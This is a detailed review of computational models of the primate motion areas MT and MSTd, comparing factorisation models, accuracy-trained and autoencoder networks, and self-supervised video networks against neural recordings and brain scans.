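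Sideways movement is harder to separate from turning. Stepping right at 0.4 metres per second in front of a wall 4 metres away moves every image point left at 0.1 per second. Turning right at 0.1 radians per second moves the centre of the image left at the same rate, and points at x = ±0.5 slightly faster, at 0.125. To tell stepping from turning, the observer needs a wide view or objects at several depths.

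Combining the movements also hides the heading. When someone walks straight ahead, the image streams away from a single still point that marks the direction of travel. If the walker in the example also turns right at 0.1 radians per second, the two motions cancel at x = 0.5, which puts the still point 27 degrees to the right of the true heading.

### How MSTd neurons respond

Physiologists show an animal the flow from many simulated movements and find the movement that an MSTd neuron responds to most strongly. They describe a translation by its direction and a rotation by its axis, which is vertical for yaw. Layton and Steinmetz (2024), in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, compare models mainly with recordings that Takahashi and colleagues published in 2007. Of 307 neurons, 19% preferred translation within 30 degrees of the left–right axis, 25%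 within 30 degrees of the up–down axis, and only 7% within 30 degrees of the forward–backward axis. If preferences were spread evenly over all directions, each figure would be about 13%. For rotation, 28% of 127 neurons preferred yaw, 21% pitch and 1% roll.

Few neurons prefer forward movement, although animals mostly travel that way. Neurons with other preferences can still discriminate forward headings well, because a neuron is most useful for telling two headings apart where its response changes fastest, not where it peaks. For example, if a neuron prefers rightward movement and its response is 1 + cos(angle from rightward), a 1-degree change in heading alters the response by 0.00015 near rightward and by 0.017 near straight ahead, over a hundred times as much. In recordings by Gu and colleagues, most MSTd neurons discriminated best around forward headings, and a smaller group discriminated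 best around backward ones.

A neuron's preferred translation and preferred rotation are usually about 90 degrees apart, as expected if the neuron responds to motion in one direction across the image. Rightward image motion occurs both when the animal moves left, along the left–right axis, and when it turns left, about the vertical axis, and these axes are perpendicular. The evidence for this link is that the neurons cluster tightly around 90 degrees. The median alone is not enough, because random pairs of directions in space also have a median gap of 90 degrees.

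Electrical stimulation of MST changes monkeys' judgements of heading, so the area contributes to perceiving self-motion. It could do so without being optimised to estimate self-motion, if it represents optic flow in general and other areas estimate heading from that representation.

### The factorisation model

In 2016 Michael Beyeler, Nikil Dutt and Jeffrey Krichmar proposed a model of MSTd whose only task is to form a general description of MT activity, and it uses no labels.

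1. Simulate thousands of flow fields on a 15 by 15 grid covering 90 degrees of the visual field. The observer moves in any direction at walking speed, turns at up to 10 degrees per second, and faces a wall or looks down at a ground plane.
2. Convert each flow field into the responses of 9,000 MT units, with eight preferred directions and five preferred speeds at each of the 225 grid points.
3. Put the responses in a table A, with one row per flow field and one column per MT unit.
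4. Find two smaller tables, H and W, whose product approximates A, without using any negative numbers.
5. Treat each row of W as the connections from MT to one MSTd unit.

An MT unit's response to local motion with direction θ and speed v is

a = exp(3[cos(θ − θ_p) − 1]) · exp(−[ln((v + 0.33)/(v_p + 0.33))]² / (2 × 1.16²)),

where θ_p and v_p are its preferred direction and speed. The constants come from recordings in MT. A unit that prefers 8 degrees per second responds to motion at 4 degrees per second, 45 degrees away from its preferred direction, at 0.415 × 0.853, or about 0.35 of its maximum.

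The fourth step is non-negative matrix factorisation. It minimises the average squared difference between A and HW. With 64 MSTd units, each row of A becomes a mixture of 64 fixed patterns:

A_i ≈ h_i1 W_1 + h_i2 W_2 + … + h_i64 W_64.

Because no weight can be negative, one pattern cannot cancel an unwanted part of another. The method therefore tends to find patterns that each cover part of the input. When Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied it to photographs of faces, the patterns resembled parts of faces. Applied to MT activity, the method gives patches of flow that mix translation and rotation, much as MSTd receptive fields do. For a new flow field, the model computes each MSTd unit's response by adding up its MT inputs, weighted by the unit's row of W, without repeating the factorisation.

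Beyeler's group repeated the procedure from 14 random starting points to get 896 units. The units tended to prefer sideways and vertical translation and rarely preferred roll. Their preferred translations and rotations were about 90 degrees apart. A linear readout from 144 of them estimated heading in simple flow fields with an average error of about 6 degrees. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019), the group emphasizes that this code uses only 64 simulated MSTd neurons to represent 9,000 MT inputs, and argues that the same principle accounts for neurons in other brain areas.

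The model could also explain why physiologists disagreed about MSTd neurons. Early studies found that most of these neurons prefer expanding flow, while later ones found mostly sideways preferences. The early experimenters had often searched for neurons with an expanding pattern. When Beyeler and colleagues sampled model units with a similar bias towards those that responded strongly to expansion, most of the selected units preferred expansion. Preferences were spread much more evenly across the whole population.

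The group tried several numbers of units and chose 64 because it gave receptive fields most like those in MSTd, though it also gave the smallest heading errors. The model was therefore partly fitted to the data it was meant to explain.

### Accurate networks compared with MSTd

Layton and Steinmetz trained convolutional networks on the same kind of flow fields to estimate heading and the three rotation rates. They searched randomly over designs and kept the network that was most accurate on separate validation examples. It had one convolutional layer and five further layers of 2,631 to 7,566 units each. Each convolutional filter covered only 2 by 2 grid points and came to respond to one local direction of motion, like simple MT neurons.

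On 3,015 new flow fields that combined translation and rotation in any direction, the network's average error was 5.5 degrees for translation and 0.2 degrees per second for rotation. Linear readouts from the factorisation model had errors about twice those of the least accurate networks, which had to use non-negative weights. Non-negativity is probably not the main reason for the factorisation model's larger errors, because principal component analysis, which allows negative weights, did just as badly. The mean squared error for translation was 4,962 with principal components and 237 with the network, which corresponds to typical errors of about 70 and 15 degrees.

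Nearly all the models were accurate to within a few degrees when the flow came from pure rotation, or from pure translation within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The good heading estimates reported in 2016 came from simple tests like these.

To compare the models with MSTd, Layton and Steinmetz measured the tuning of units in each network's last hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of units or neurons whose preferred direction or axis lies within 30 degrees of each main axis. The counts for the original factorisation model come from Beyeler and colleagues.

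| | Left–right | Forward–back | Up–down | Yaw | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly scattered preferences | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| MSTd neurons | 19 | 7 | 25 | 28 | 21 | 0.8 |
| Network trained for accuracy | 13 | 8 | 25 | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Network with non-negative weights | 42 | 3 | 36 | 41 | 9 | 4 |
| Factorisation model, 2016 | 27 | 0.6 | 21 | 24 | 37 | 0.4 |
| Factorisation model, refitted in 2024 | 7 | 0.4 | 44 | 50 | 8 | 0.4 |

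By these counts, the accurate network is closer to MSTd on translation than the refitted factorisation model is. Layton and Steinmetz still judge the factorisation model the better match, because the counts don't show how the remaining preferences are distributed. Many of the network's units prefer backward movement, which few neurons do. If one ignores the up–down component of each preference, the factorisation model's units cluster around left and right, as the neurons do.

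Other measures favour the factorisation model more clearly. Like MSTd neurons, its units each respond to a single range of rotation axes, whereas many of the network's units respond to several unrelated ones. The angles between its units' preferred translation and rotation peak distinctly at 90 degrees, while the network's vary widely. The network's units also discriminate best between backward headings, unlike most MSTd neurons. In the factorisation model, discrimination peaks near straight ahead, but it also dips sharply at the main axes, which does not happen in MSTd. The two models hardly differ in the strength of their heading tuning, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The median is 0.53 for the network and 0.55 for the factorisation model, compared with a mean of 0.48 in MSTd.

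The two rows for the factorisation model differ more than I would expect for two versions of the same model. Layton and Steinmetz followed the 2016 description closely, but they used a different fitting algorithm and tested 514 directions instead of 26. They report that the original algorithm gave similar results, so the test patterns may explain more of the difference. Whatever the cause, a few percentages are a weak basis for ranking models.

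Layton and Steinmetz suggest that accuracy may be the wrong goal for MSTd. People can judge heading to within about 1 degree, but only in easy displays with pure translation near straight ahead. Their errors reach about 15 degrees over the full horizontal circle, and 10 to 15 degrees when the flow also contains rotation, even for headings within 6 degrees of straight ahead. A brain area that supports judgements like these need not contain a precise estimate of every movement. This idea could be tested in monkeys by decoding self-motion from MSTd neurons while the animal sees complex combinations of translation and rotation. Accurate decoding would favour the networks, and poor decoding would favour the factorisation model.

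### Which feature of the factorisation model matters

The factorisation model differs from the accurate networks in its goal, its input, its non-negative weights and its sparse activity, meaning that only some units respond to any one flow field. The 2024 study tried to separate the effects of these differences by changing the networks. Non-negative weights made the units' rotation tuning more like that of MSTd but did not do the same for their preferred translations. A penalty on large weights, meant to encourage sparseness, did not help either, and it left 98% of the units unresponsive to any test pattern, so some of the comparisons for these variants rest on a few dozen units. Giving an accuracy-trained network the 9,000 MT units as input instead of the arrows also made little difference to its tuning.

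None of these variants changed the goal. A 2026 comparison did so, using 54 networks. Some learned to estimate self-motion from labels. Others were autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input after passing it through a hidden layer. If a_m is the input to the network from MT unit m and â_m is the network's reconstruction, training reduces

Σ_m (a_m − â_m)².

Within each group, some networks received the arrows and others received MT-like responses. Accuracy at estimating self-motion did not predict how well a network matched MSTd tuning. Autoencoders with MT-like input consistently matched it best.

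The results also cast doubt on two explanations for the factorisation model's success. Forcing autoencoders and other networks to use sparse activity or non-negative weights did not improve the match and often made it worse. Limiting the number of units also made little difference. The match therefore seems to depend on reconstructing MT-like activity, not on compressing it. *What Do Deep Neural Networks Reveal About the Neural Mechanisms of Self-Motion* (Layton, 2026) concludes that the brain may put an efficient representation ahead of accuracy. The results from the 54 networks support the doubt about accuracy, but they give little reason to think that the brain prioritises efficiency instead, at least if efficiency means using few units.

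The MT-like input probably matters so much for autoencoders partly because it weighs fast and slow motion more evenly than flow vectors do. When a network reconstructs flow vectors, a 10% error at 32 degrees per second adds 256 times as much to a squared-error loss as a 10% error at 2 degrees per second. The network will therefore concentrate on fast flow, which comes mostly from nearby surfaces and the edges of the view. MT units are tuned to speed on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the same percentage error counts about equally at either speed, and the network has to describe the whole pattern.

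The two visual streams may differ less than Layton's work suggests. It contrasts the ventral stream, where accurate image classifiers predict neurons well, with MSTd, where accuracy on the chosen task does not help. But networks trained without labels predict IT about as well as classifiers do, and beyond a certain point more accurate classifiers do not predict it better. So modelling either stream may not require a network that is as accurate as possible on one labelled task.

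### Realistic scenes

In the 2024 training set, every direction of movement was equally common, including backwards. Animals mostly move forwards, so some of the network's odd preferences may come from its training examples rather than its goal. Lyon and Layton (2025), in *The influence of realistic optic flow and ecological self-motion statistics*, tested this by using the Unity game engine to generate films of self-motion through a cluttered warehouse and outdoor scenes, then training networks on the resulting flow. These networks matched MSTd tuning better than networks trained on simple clouds of dots. The match also improved, for instance in preferred translation, when the self-motion was based on measurements of how infants and their mothers move, in which expansion is more common than contraction.

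This weakens the case against accuracy as a goal. The accurate networks of 2024 learned from a wall or from a ground plane 10 metres below the eye, much farther than the ground is from a walking person's eyes. In a cluttered scene, neighbouring points often lie at very different depths, which is the information that separates translation from rotation. A network trained in such scenes may solve the task differently. However, the conference abstract does not give the size of the improvement or compare these networks with autoencoders trained on the same scenes, which might improve just as much.

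### A hierarchical autoencoder tested on MT

Reconstruction has also done well at predicting recorded MT responses, as opposed to matching tuning. Vafaii and colleagues simulated an observer who moves while looking at a fixed point on the background, as a separate object moves through the scene. Eleven numbers determine each flow field: two for the point of gaze, three for the observer's velocity and six for the object's position and velocity. The network received only the flow, on a 17 by 17 grid, and had to reconstruct it.

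Their model is a variational autoencoder. Instead of passing on one value for each hidden variable, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the decoder reconstructs the flow from a random sample. Training minimises

(average length of the error in each flow arrow) + β · KL,

where KL measures how far the encoder's distributions depart from a prior expectation, and β sets how much that counts. In the hierarchical version, 420 hidden variables form 21 groups at three spatial scales, and the distribution in each group depends on the groups before it. The input has 2 × 17 × 17 = 578 numbers, so the model compresses it only a little.

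The hierarchical model learned to separate the causes of the flow without labels for them. Linear readouts from its hidden variables explained on average 90% of the variance in the 11 numbers, compared with 55% for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 24% for the raw flow. The model could even recover the object's own velocity, which requires discounting the flow caused by the observer. The two goals are therefore not necessarily opposed, since accurate estimates of self-motion can emerge from reconstruction.

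Vafaii and colleagues then predicted the responses of 141 MT neurons to moving dots with ridge regression. The best hierarchical model reached a correlation of 0.517, about twice DorsalNet's 0.251 on the same kind of recording. But this is not a like-for-like comparison:

- DorsalNet's score comes from the 2021 study, which used the 84 neurons that are publicly available, not all 141.
- DorsalNet had to measure the motion of the dots from the pixels. The autoencoders received the velocities directly, so they began with the information that MT neurons are thought to extract.
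- Vafaii and colleagues chose the best response delay and the best ridge penalty for each neuron. They quoted the 2021 score and did not refit DorsalNet by the same procedure.

Comparisons among their own models are fairer, because the input and the readout stay the same. An ordinary variational autoencoder reached 0.509, and a plain autoencoder, with neither hierarchy nor random sampling, reached 0.495. With standard errors of about 0.018, these scores are hard to tell apart. Most of the gain over DorsalNet therefore does not come from hierarchy, and much of it may come from the input. Running DorsalNet's readout procedure directly on the flow arrows, without any network, would show how much the input contributes.

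The hierarchy did change how the predictions came about. For each neuron, the group measured how much the prediction suffered when they shuffled each hidden variable, turned these losses into shares p_k that add up to 1, and computed

alignment = 1 + Σ_k p_k log_K p_k,

where K is the number of variables, 420. The score is 1 if a single variable does all the work and 0 if all contribute equally. If 20 variables shared the work evenly, it would be about 0.5. Hierarchical models scored higher than non-hierarchical ones at almost every value of β. This suggests that their variables are individually more like neurons, though any one of them might still be a poor match. In a doctoral dissertation, Vafaii (2023), in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, concludes that hierarchy and probabilistic inference both play a critical role. For predicting the responses, the scores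 do not bear this out.

The content of the simulated scenes mattered more. With β at 0.8, the hierarchical model scored 0.517 after training on scenes with both self-motion and a moving object, 0.450 with self-motion alone, and 0.465 with a moving object alone. A network trained only on the flow from its own movement, as DorsalNet was, may therefore lack something that MT neurons have. However, at β = 5 the advantage of training on both shrinks to 0.017, about one standard error.

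### Tuning, responses and a single area

All the MSTd comparisons used small, noise-free flow fields that show a single instant, whereas MT's estimate of the flow is noisy and changes over time. Maus and Layton found in 2022 that accurate networks do not make the same errors as people when objects move independently, when the flow is sparse or when the observer rotates. Adding connections that carry information from one moment to the next made the networks' judgements more like people's. These connections might also make the networks' tuning more like MSTd's, although the factorisation model comes close without them.

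Another weakness of the 2024 comparison is that Layton and Steinmetz examined only the last hidden layer of each network, which directly feeds the estimates of self-motion. In other comparisons an earlier layer has often matched best, so a middle layer of the accurate network might have resembled MSTd more closely.

Matching tuning statistics is also a different test from predicting responses. The statistics come from a few hundred neurons, so they have sampling error. Of 127 neurons, 28% prefer yaw, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the network's 31% agrees with the data and the refitted factorisation model's 50% does not. DorsalNet, which learned to estimate self-motion, predicted a good part of the responses recorded in MST, so the doubts about accuracy come from a kind of test that was not applied to it.

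The recordings of Trepka and colleagues would allow a direct comparison of the two objectives. Standard software could estimate the flow in each video clip, and an accuracy-trained network and an autoencoder could both take that flow as input, with the same MT-like coding and the same fitted readout. MT and MST would need separate analyses, because the MSTd studies and the autoencoder study of MT have each tested only one area so far. Reconstruction might explain MT and self-motion estimation might explain MSTd, or the other way round.

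Neither goal, as modelled here, accounts for everything MSTd does. Its neurons also respond to signals from the balance organs of the inner ear when the animal physically moves. These signals would help a network estimate self-motion, but a network that only reconstructs visual flow does not need them.

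## Networks trained on video, as models of both pathways

Researchers chose self-motion estimation and flow reconstruction to model the dorsal stream, just as they had chosen object naming to model the ventral stream. An animal's two pathways, however, are not trained on separate tasks, since both receive the same moving images. If training a network on natural video with a single objective produced units resembling neurons in both pathways, modellers would not need a separate motion task, and the question of which task shaped MT would make less sense.

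### One goal and two branches

Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, tested this idea on recordings from mice. They trained networks on action clips with contrastive predictive coding, a label-free way of learning to predict video that Mineault's group had also tried. One network was an ordinary stack of space-time filters. The other split after its first layer into two identical branches that rejoined at the end, each with half as many channels as the undivided network.

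The recordings came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection in which mice watch 30-second natural films while a microscope tracks calcium in their neurons, an indirect sign of firing. Mice seem to have a ventral and a dorsal pathway, though the division is less clear than in primates. Bakhtiari and colleagues relied on earlier anatomy and physiology to identify area LM as the most ventral of five areas and area AM as the most dorsal. They grouped V1 and area PM with LM, and area AL with AM, based on which of the two each area resembled more. They then measured the representational similarity between every network layer and every area, and expressed it as a percentage of the similarity between different mice.

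The undivided network resembled the three ventral areas more closely than the other models did, including a network trained on ImageNet. But it resembled AM no more than an untrained network did, and the ImageNet network resembled AM even less. In the two-branch network, one branch came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal ones. Its match to AM rose far above the untrained level, while its match to LM and PM weakened slightly. Networks with more than two branches did no better.

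Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute this to competition between two kinds of features. To predict the next frames, a network needs features that identify an object however it moves, and features that detect a movement whatever is moving. A single feature can't both ignore motion and represent it. When both kinds share the same channels, the features that ignore motion seem to dominate, perhaps because they reduce the loss more. A second branch allows motion features to develop as well. Consistent with this, the undivided network resembled the ventral-like branch more than the dorsal-like one.

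The two-branch architecture alone did not produce a dorsal-like branch. When the group trained the same network to name actions, both branches became ventral-like and similar to each other, and neither matched AM well.

The group also tested each branch with a simple classifier. The classifier was better at sorting small photographs by object when it used the ventral-like branch, and better at judging which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in when it used the dorsal-like one. When half the dots moved at random, accuracy fell sharply with the ventral-like branch but only a little with the dorsal-like branch. With only 20% of the dots moving together, the dorsal-like branch was right almost 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer films improved only the dorsal-like branch's accuracy. Mineault's group had found no direction preference in first-layer filters after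 similar training on similar clips, but the clips apparently contain enough motion to learn from if some units are free to specialise in it.

The evidence for a dorsal branch comes mainly from one area, AM. For AL, the two networks scored about the same, and the best-matching layer was only a fifth of the way up the branch. The split also didn't improve performance on the training task. Both networks had the right continuation among their top three choices about 94% of the time, although the two-branch network had a third fewer weights. The training goal therefore did not require a separate motion pathway, and one emerged only in the network built with two branches.

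The two branches start out identical, so chance determines which one becomes dorsal. In a follow-up, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) trained one branch on self-motion first and then both together on prediction, which was enough to control the role each branch took. They suggest that a shared predictive goal plus goals specific to each pathway could explain how the pathways develop. On this view, the motion task is still necessary, but it plays a smaller role and acts early.

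### Streams from a shortage of wiring

The two-branch network does not explain why cortex has branches. One proposal is that branches save wiring, since neurons with related responses need shorter connections if they sit close together. Eshed Margalit and colleagues built this idea into a network model of the ventral stream, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. They trained it to learn useful features, with a penalty for responses that change abruptly across the sheet.

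Finzi, Margalit and colleagues, in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, used the same kind of network to model three streams in the human brain (ventral, dorsal and lateral) and compared it with a very large set of fMRI scans. Networks trained for the visual behaviours specific to each stream captured the responses and their layout poorly. A single self-supervised network with the spatial penalty predicted the responses and also reproduced the separation into streams. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the streams need not have evolved to support different behaviours.

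A poor fit counts against the tasks researchers tried, but a better dorsal task may still be found, as the changing results for self-motion networks show. Motion is also a problem for the topographic network, which researchers had evaluated only on still images, according to *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Such a network has no direction-selective units, so any similarity to the dorsal stream must come from something other than motion.

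Gu and colleagues therefore extended the method to video. Their network has space-time filters and learns from the same collection of action clips, by contrastive learning, with two clips from one video in place of two copies of one photograph. The full loss is

L = L_contrast + α Σ_k L_k,

where L_k is the spatial loss for layer k and α sets how much it counts. For each pair of units in the layer, let r be the correlation between their responses and d the distance between them on the sheet. Then

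L_k = (1 − corr(r, D)) / 2, with D = 1/(d + 1),

where the correlation runs over all the pairs. Take three units with distances of 1, 3 and 4 between them, so that D is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. If the responses of these pairs correlate at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the nearest pair is the most alike, the two lists line up exactly, and the loss is 0. If the first and last correlations change places, so that the most distant pair is the most alike, the loss rises to about 0.87.

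Training a convolutional network this way is awkward because every position shares the same filters, so changing a filter to suit one part of the sheet changes the units everywhere else. Gu and colleagues worked around this problem in stages.

1. Train the network on the contrastive goal alone.
2. Place the units on the sheet, then rearrange them so that units with correlated responses to motion lie close together.
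3. Fix the positions for good and reset all the weights to random values.
4. Train again from the beginning, with both losses.

They compare the second stage to the rough ordering that spontaneous activity in the retina gives the visual system before birth. This arrangement already builds in some smoothness, but it does not produce the final map without the spatial loss. With α at 0, the map of preferred directions broke up into tiny fragments.

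The group treated one late layer as MT and tested it with gratings drifting in 16 directions. The table gives the layer's values for α = 0.5. The direction selectivity index compares a unit's responses to its preferred direction and the opposite one. Circular variance is 0 for a unit that responds to a single direction and 1 for one that responds to all directions equally.

| | MT-like layer | Macaque MT |
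|---|---|---|
| Share of units with an index above 0.5 | 72% | about 80% |
| Median direction selectivity index | 0.68 | about 0.77 |
| Median circular variance | 0.73 | about 0.72 |
| Bandwidth of direction tuning | 93° | about 91° |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 6 | about 4.9 |

A pinwheel is a point around which neurons' preferred directions of motion run through all 360 degrees. MT has pinwheels, and they also appeared in the network without anyone specifying them.

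The agreement is good but less impressive than it looks from the five rows. Gu and colleagues calculated the bandwidth from the circular variance, so those two rows are one result. The pinwheel density depends on the area the modellers assigned to the layer, 50 square millimetres, which is in line with the size of macaque MT. They also tried a range of values for the weight α and chose 0.5 because it brought the layer closest to the macaque figures, so this one parameter was in effect fitted to the monkey data. At 1.25 the map broke up again, and at 2.5 it became uniform.

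The spatial loss mainly explains the map, not the preference for direction. With α at 0, the units were already sharply tuned, with a peak 61.5 degrees wide at half height, compared with 68.2 degrees at 0.5. Direction selectivity must therefore have come from the filters, the clips and the contrastive goal. The study did not compare that goal with another or predict the responses of any recorded neuron.

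### Video networks and human brain scans

Most of the evidence on newer and larger video networks comes from brain scans of people. An early attempt used a network that engineers had modelled loosely on the two streams, with one part that processes frames and another that processes optical flow. Richard, Pinho and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing deep video representation to match brain activity*, scanned ten people during natural films and mapped where each part predicted activity better. Low-level flow features did better in cortex that handles the edge of the visual field and high-level frame features did better in cortex that handles the centre, and the boundary between them did not follow the borders of visual areas.

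Later comparisons also link motion to areas beyond the dorsal stream. *Comparing Representations in Static and Dynamic Vision Models to the Human Brain* tested networks against brain scans of 15 people watching *Forrest Gump*. Among networks trained on the same action videos, those that processed motion matched the brain better than one that processed single frames, in the ventral stream as well as in the dorsal, lateral and parietal regions. But an ordinary ImageNet network, trained only on still images, matched the brain almost as well as the motion networks.

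*One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos* (Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of this kind. It separated the effects of four factors: whether a network combines frames over time, what it learned to classify, its architecture and its training videos. The best convolutional networks and the best transformers scored about the same. According to Höfling and colleagues' summary of the study, networks that process video had an advantage in early visual regions, while training on meaningful categories mattered most in the higher regions of both streams. If the brain used motion mainly in MT, we would expect video networks to have their largest advantage there rather than in early visual regions.

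The highest overall scores have since come from V-JEPA 2, a large self-supervised video network trained to predict the learned features of missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. It scored best among the 47 networks that Höfling and colleagues tested, across early, ventral and dorsal regions including MT and MST. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* draws the strongest conclusion from results of this type. It traces the hierarchy of visual processing to two abilities, recognising objects and recognising motion regardless of appearance, and reports that both emerge from one goal, modelling how the world changes. It also finds that the two abilities spread continuously over the cortex and do not divide into streams. That would support the idea of a single goal but undermine the two-pathway account that the goal was supposed to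 explain.

V-JEPA 2 nevertheless failed the stricter test used by Höfling and colleagues for most regions. In this test, a layer must reproduce a region's characteristic list of similarities to the other regions. With a fitted readout, V-JEPA 2 could predict V1 and the higher areas about equally well. A true model of V1 should predict the higher areas less well than V1, because they contain features that V1 lacks. V-JEPA 2's features may be so varied that a readout can use them to predict any region.

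### Does the brain generate the next second?

Bang, Chung and Kim (2026) examined prediction more directly in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, using the same scans of ten people watching 1,102 three-second clips. Their main network, Helios, generates video by starting from noise and removing it in 50 steps. They gave it each clip and had it generate the following second. Then they fitted readouts to predict the brain responses from its internal activity during generation.

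This activity predicted the responses far better than the encoded clip that the network received as input. That is a weak test, because the encoded clip has not passed through any of the network's 40 layers, and almost any deep layer would probably predict the responses better. A comparison with the earlier network that Helios was developed from is more informative. That network can restore a noisy video but cannot continue one, and Bang and colleagues used it to reconstruct the clip that people had seen. The scores below are shares of explainable variance.

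| Region | Generating the next second | Reconstructing the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Early visual areas | 0.317 | 0.310 |
| Dorsal stream | 0.299 | 0.272 |
| Ventral stream | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| MT and its neighbours | 0.436 | 0.363 |

Generating the future gave no advantage in primary visual cortex. The advantage was largest around MT and nearly as large in the ventral stream. Bang and colleagues take this as possible indirect evidence that the higher visual areas compute something about the future.

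The network's activity may simply summarize what the person saw rather than forecast what comes next. Helios always had a clean copy of the clip, while the reconstructing network had only a noisy one. The best match also came at the first step of generation, when the future frames were still noise, so anything in them that tracked the brain must have come from the clip. Bang and colleagues suggest instead that the network holds many possible futures open at that step. Giving both networks an equally clean clip would help decide between these explanations. In any case, self-supervised video networks still matched the brain best, though by a smaller margin in the higher areas.

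### What a scanner cannot show about a neuron

Trepka and colleagues consider fMRI unsuitable for modelling single neurons because its resolution is too coarse in both space and time. The coarse spatial resolution is a serious problem in MT, where neurons are mapped by the direction they prefer. The *Forrest Gump* study scanned the brain in cubes 3 millimetres across, each covering about 9 square millimetres of cortex. If human MT is arranged like the macaque's, with about 4.9 pinwheels per square millimetre, a cube contains some 44 pinwheels, each surrounded by neurons preferring every direction. The average response of these neurons hardly depends on the direction of motion. A network with no direction-selective units could therefore predict the cube's signal well, as long as it registered how much contrast or clutter the scene contained. This may be why the ImageNet network did so well.

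The fMRI studies also lose detail in time. Those that use three-second clips reduce each person's response to a clip to one number per location, whereas an MT neuron's firing changes within a fraction of a second. Bakhtiari and colleagues think this explains why their results contradict an earlier fMRI study, in which a network trained to name actions matched the human dorsal stream. In their view, scans are biased towards slowly changing features and miss the fast responses to movement that set dorsal neurons apart. Sartzetaki, Zonneveld and colleagues, in *The Human Brain as a Dynamic Mixture of Expert Models*, have turned to EEG, which follows brain activity from moment to moment but locates it even less precisely than fMRI.

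Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2024), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways and their alignment to neural networks*, asked why models often fail to reflect the differences between the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams. In their 2025 paper of almost the same name, networks aligned closely with all three streams, whether measured by fitted readouts or by representational similarity. Both scores ignore rotations of the response space, so neither is sensitive to what individual units prefer. A high score in both pathways may therefore hide differences in tuning that a model of both should reproduce.

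Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, fitted V-JEPA 2 to fMRI data and searched for generated videos that should activate a chosen brain region as strongly as possible. They then compared the predicted response to each video with the predicted response to its first frame, held still. Movement raised predicted activity by 0.61 units in MT but by only 0.14 in a face-selective region of the ventral stream, a difference in the direction physiologists would expect. The group did not test these predictions by showing the videos to people in a scanner.

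### Shapes that only motion reveals

Natural clips are a weak test of whether a network uses motion, because a still frame already contains much of the information. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* (Bai, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 2,520 rendered videos of abstract three-dimensional shapes, each lasting 400 milliseconds, in which the object turns through 50 degrees. The object and the background have the same kind of high-contrast texture, which camouflages the object until it moves. People matched the shapes almost perfectly even when the texture changed.

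The group recorded from electrode arrays implanted in macaques, in three parts of IT and in two regions further along the dorsal pathway, 7op and Tpt. They could decode the shapes from both pathways. Shape information from the dorsal regions agreed with human judgements better than shape information from IT did, which is unexpected if the ventral stream is responsible for processing shape.

They then compared 1,280 networks with the recordings, including ImageNet classifiers, image networks trained without labels, video classifiers, and autoregressive video networks, which learn to predict missing features of natural videos. The autoregressive networks best matched the neurons in both pathways, as well as human behaviour. In general, networks that predicted the neurons better were also better at matching shapes across textures.

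This is the most direct support so far for the idea that one goal serves both pathways in primates. The recordings come from electrodes, and the stimuli require the use of motion. The comparison with video classifiers matters most because those networks also take in motion, so access to several frames cannot fully explain the predictive networks' advantage. But the predictive networks may also have been larger or trained on more video. The published account is a conference abstract without scores, so readers cannot tell how far ahead these networks were or how much of the neurons' responses they left unexplained.

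The study's dorsal regions do not include MT or MST, and a network could represent the shape of a rotating object well without resembling the neurons that first measure its motion. Trepka and colleagues tested a self-motion network and an action network on MT and MST, but no network trained to predict video. Adding one to their comparison would show whether it can match the small network fitted directly to those neurons.
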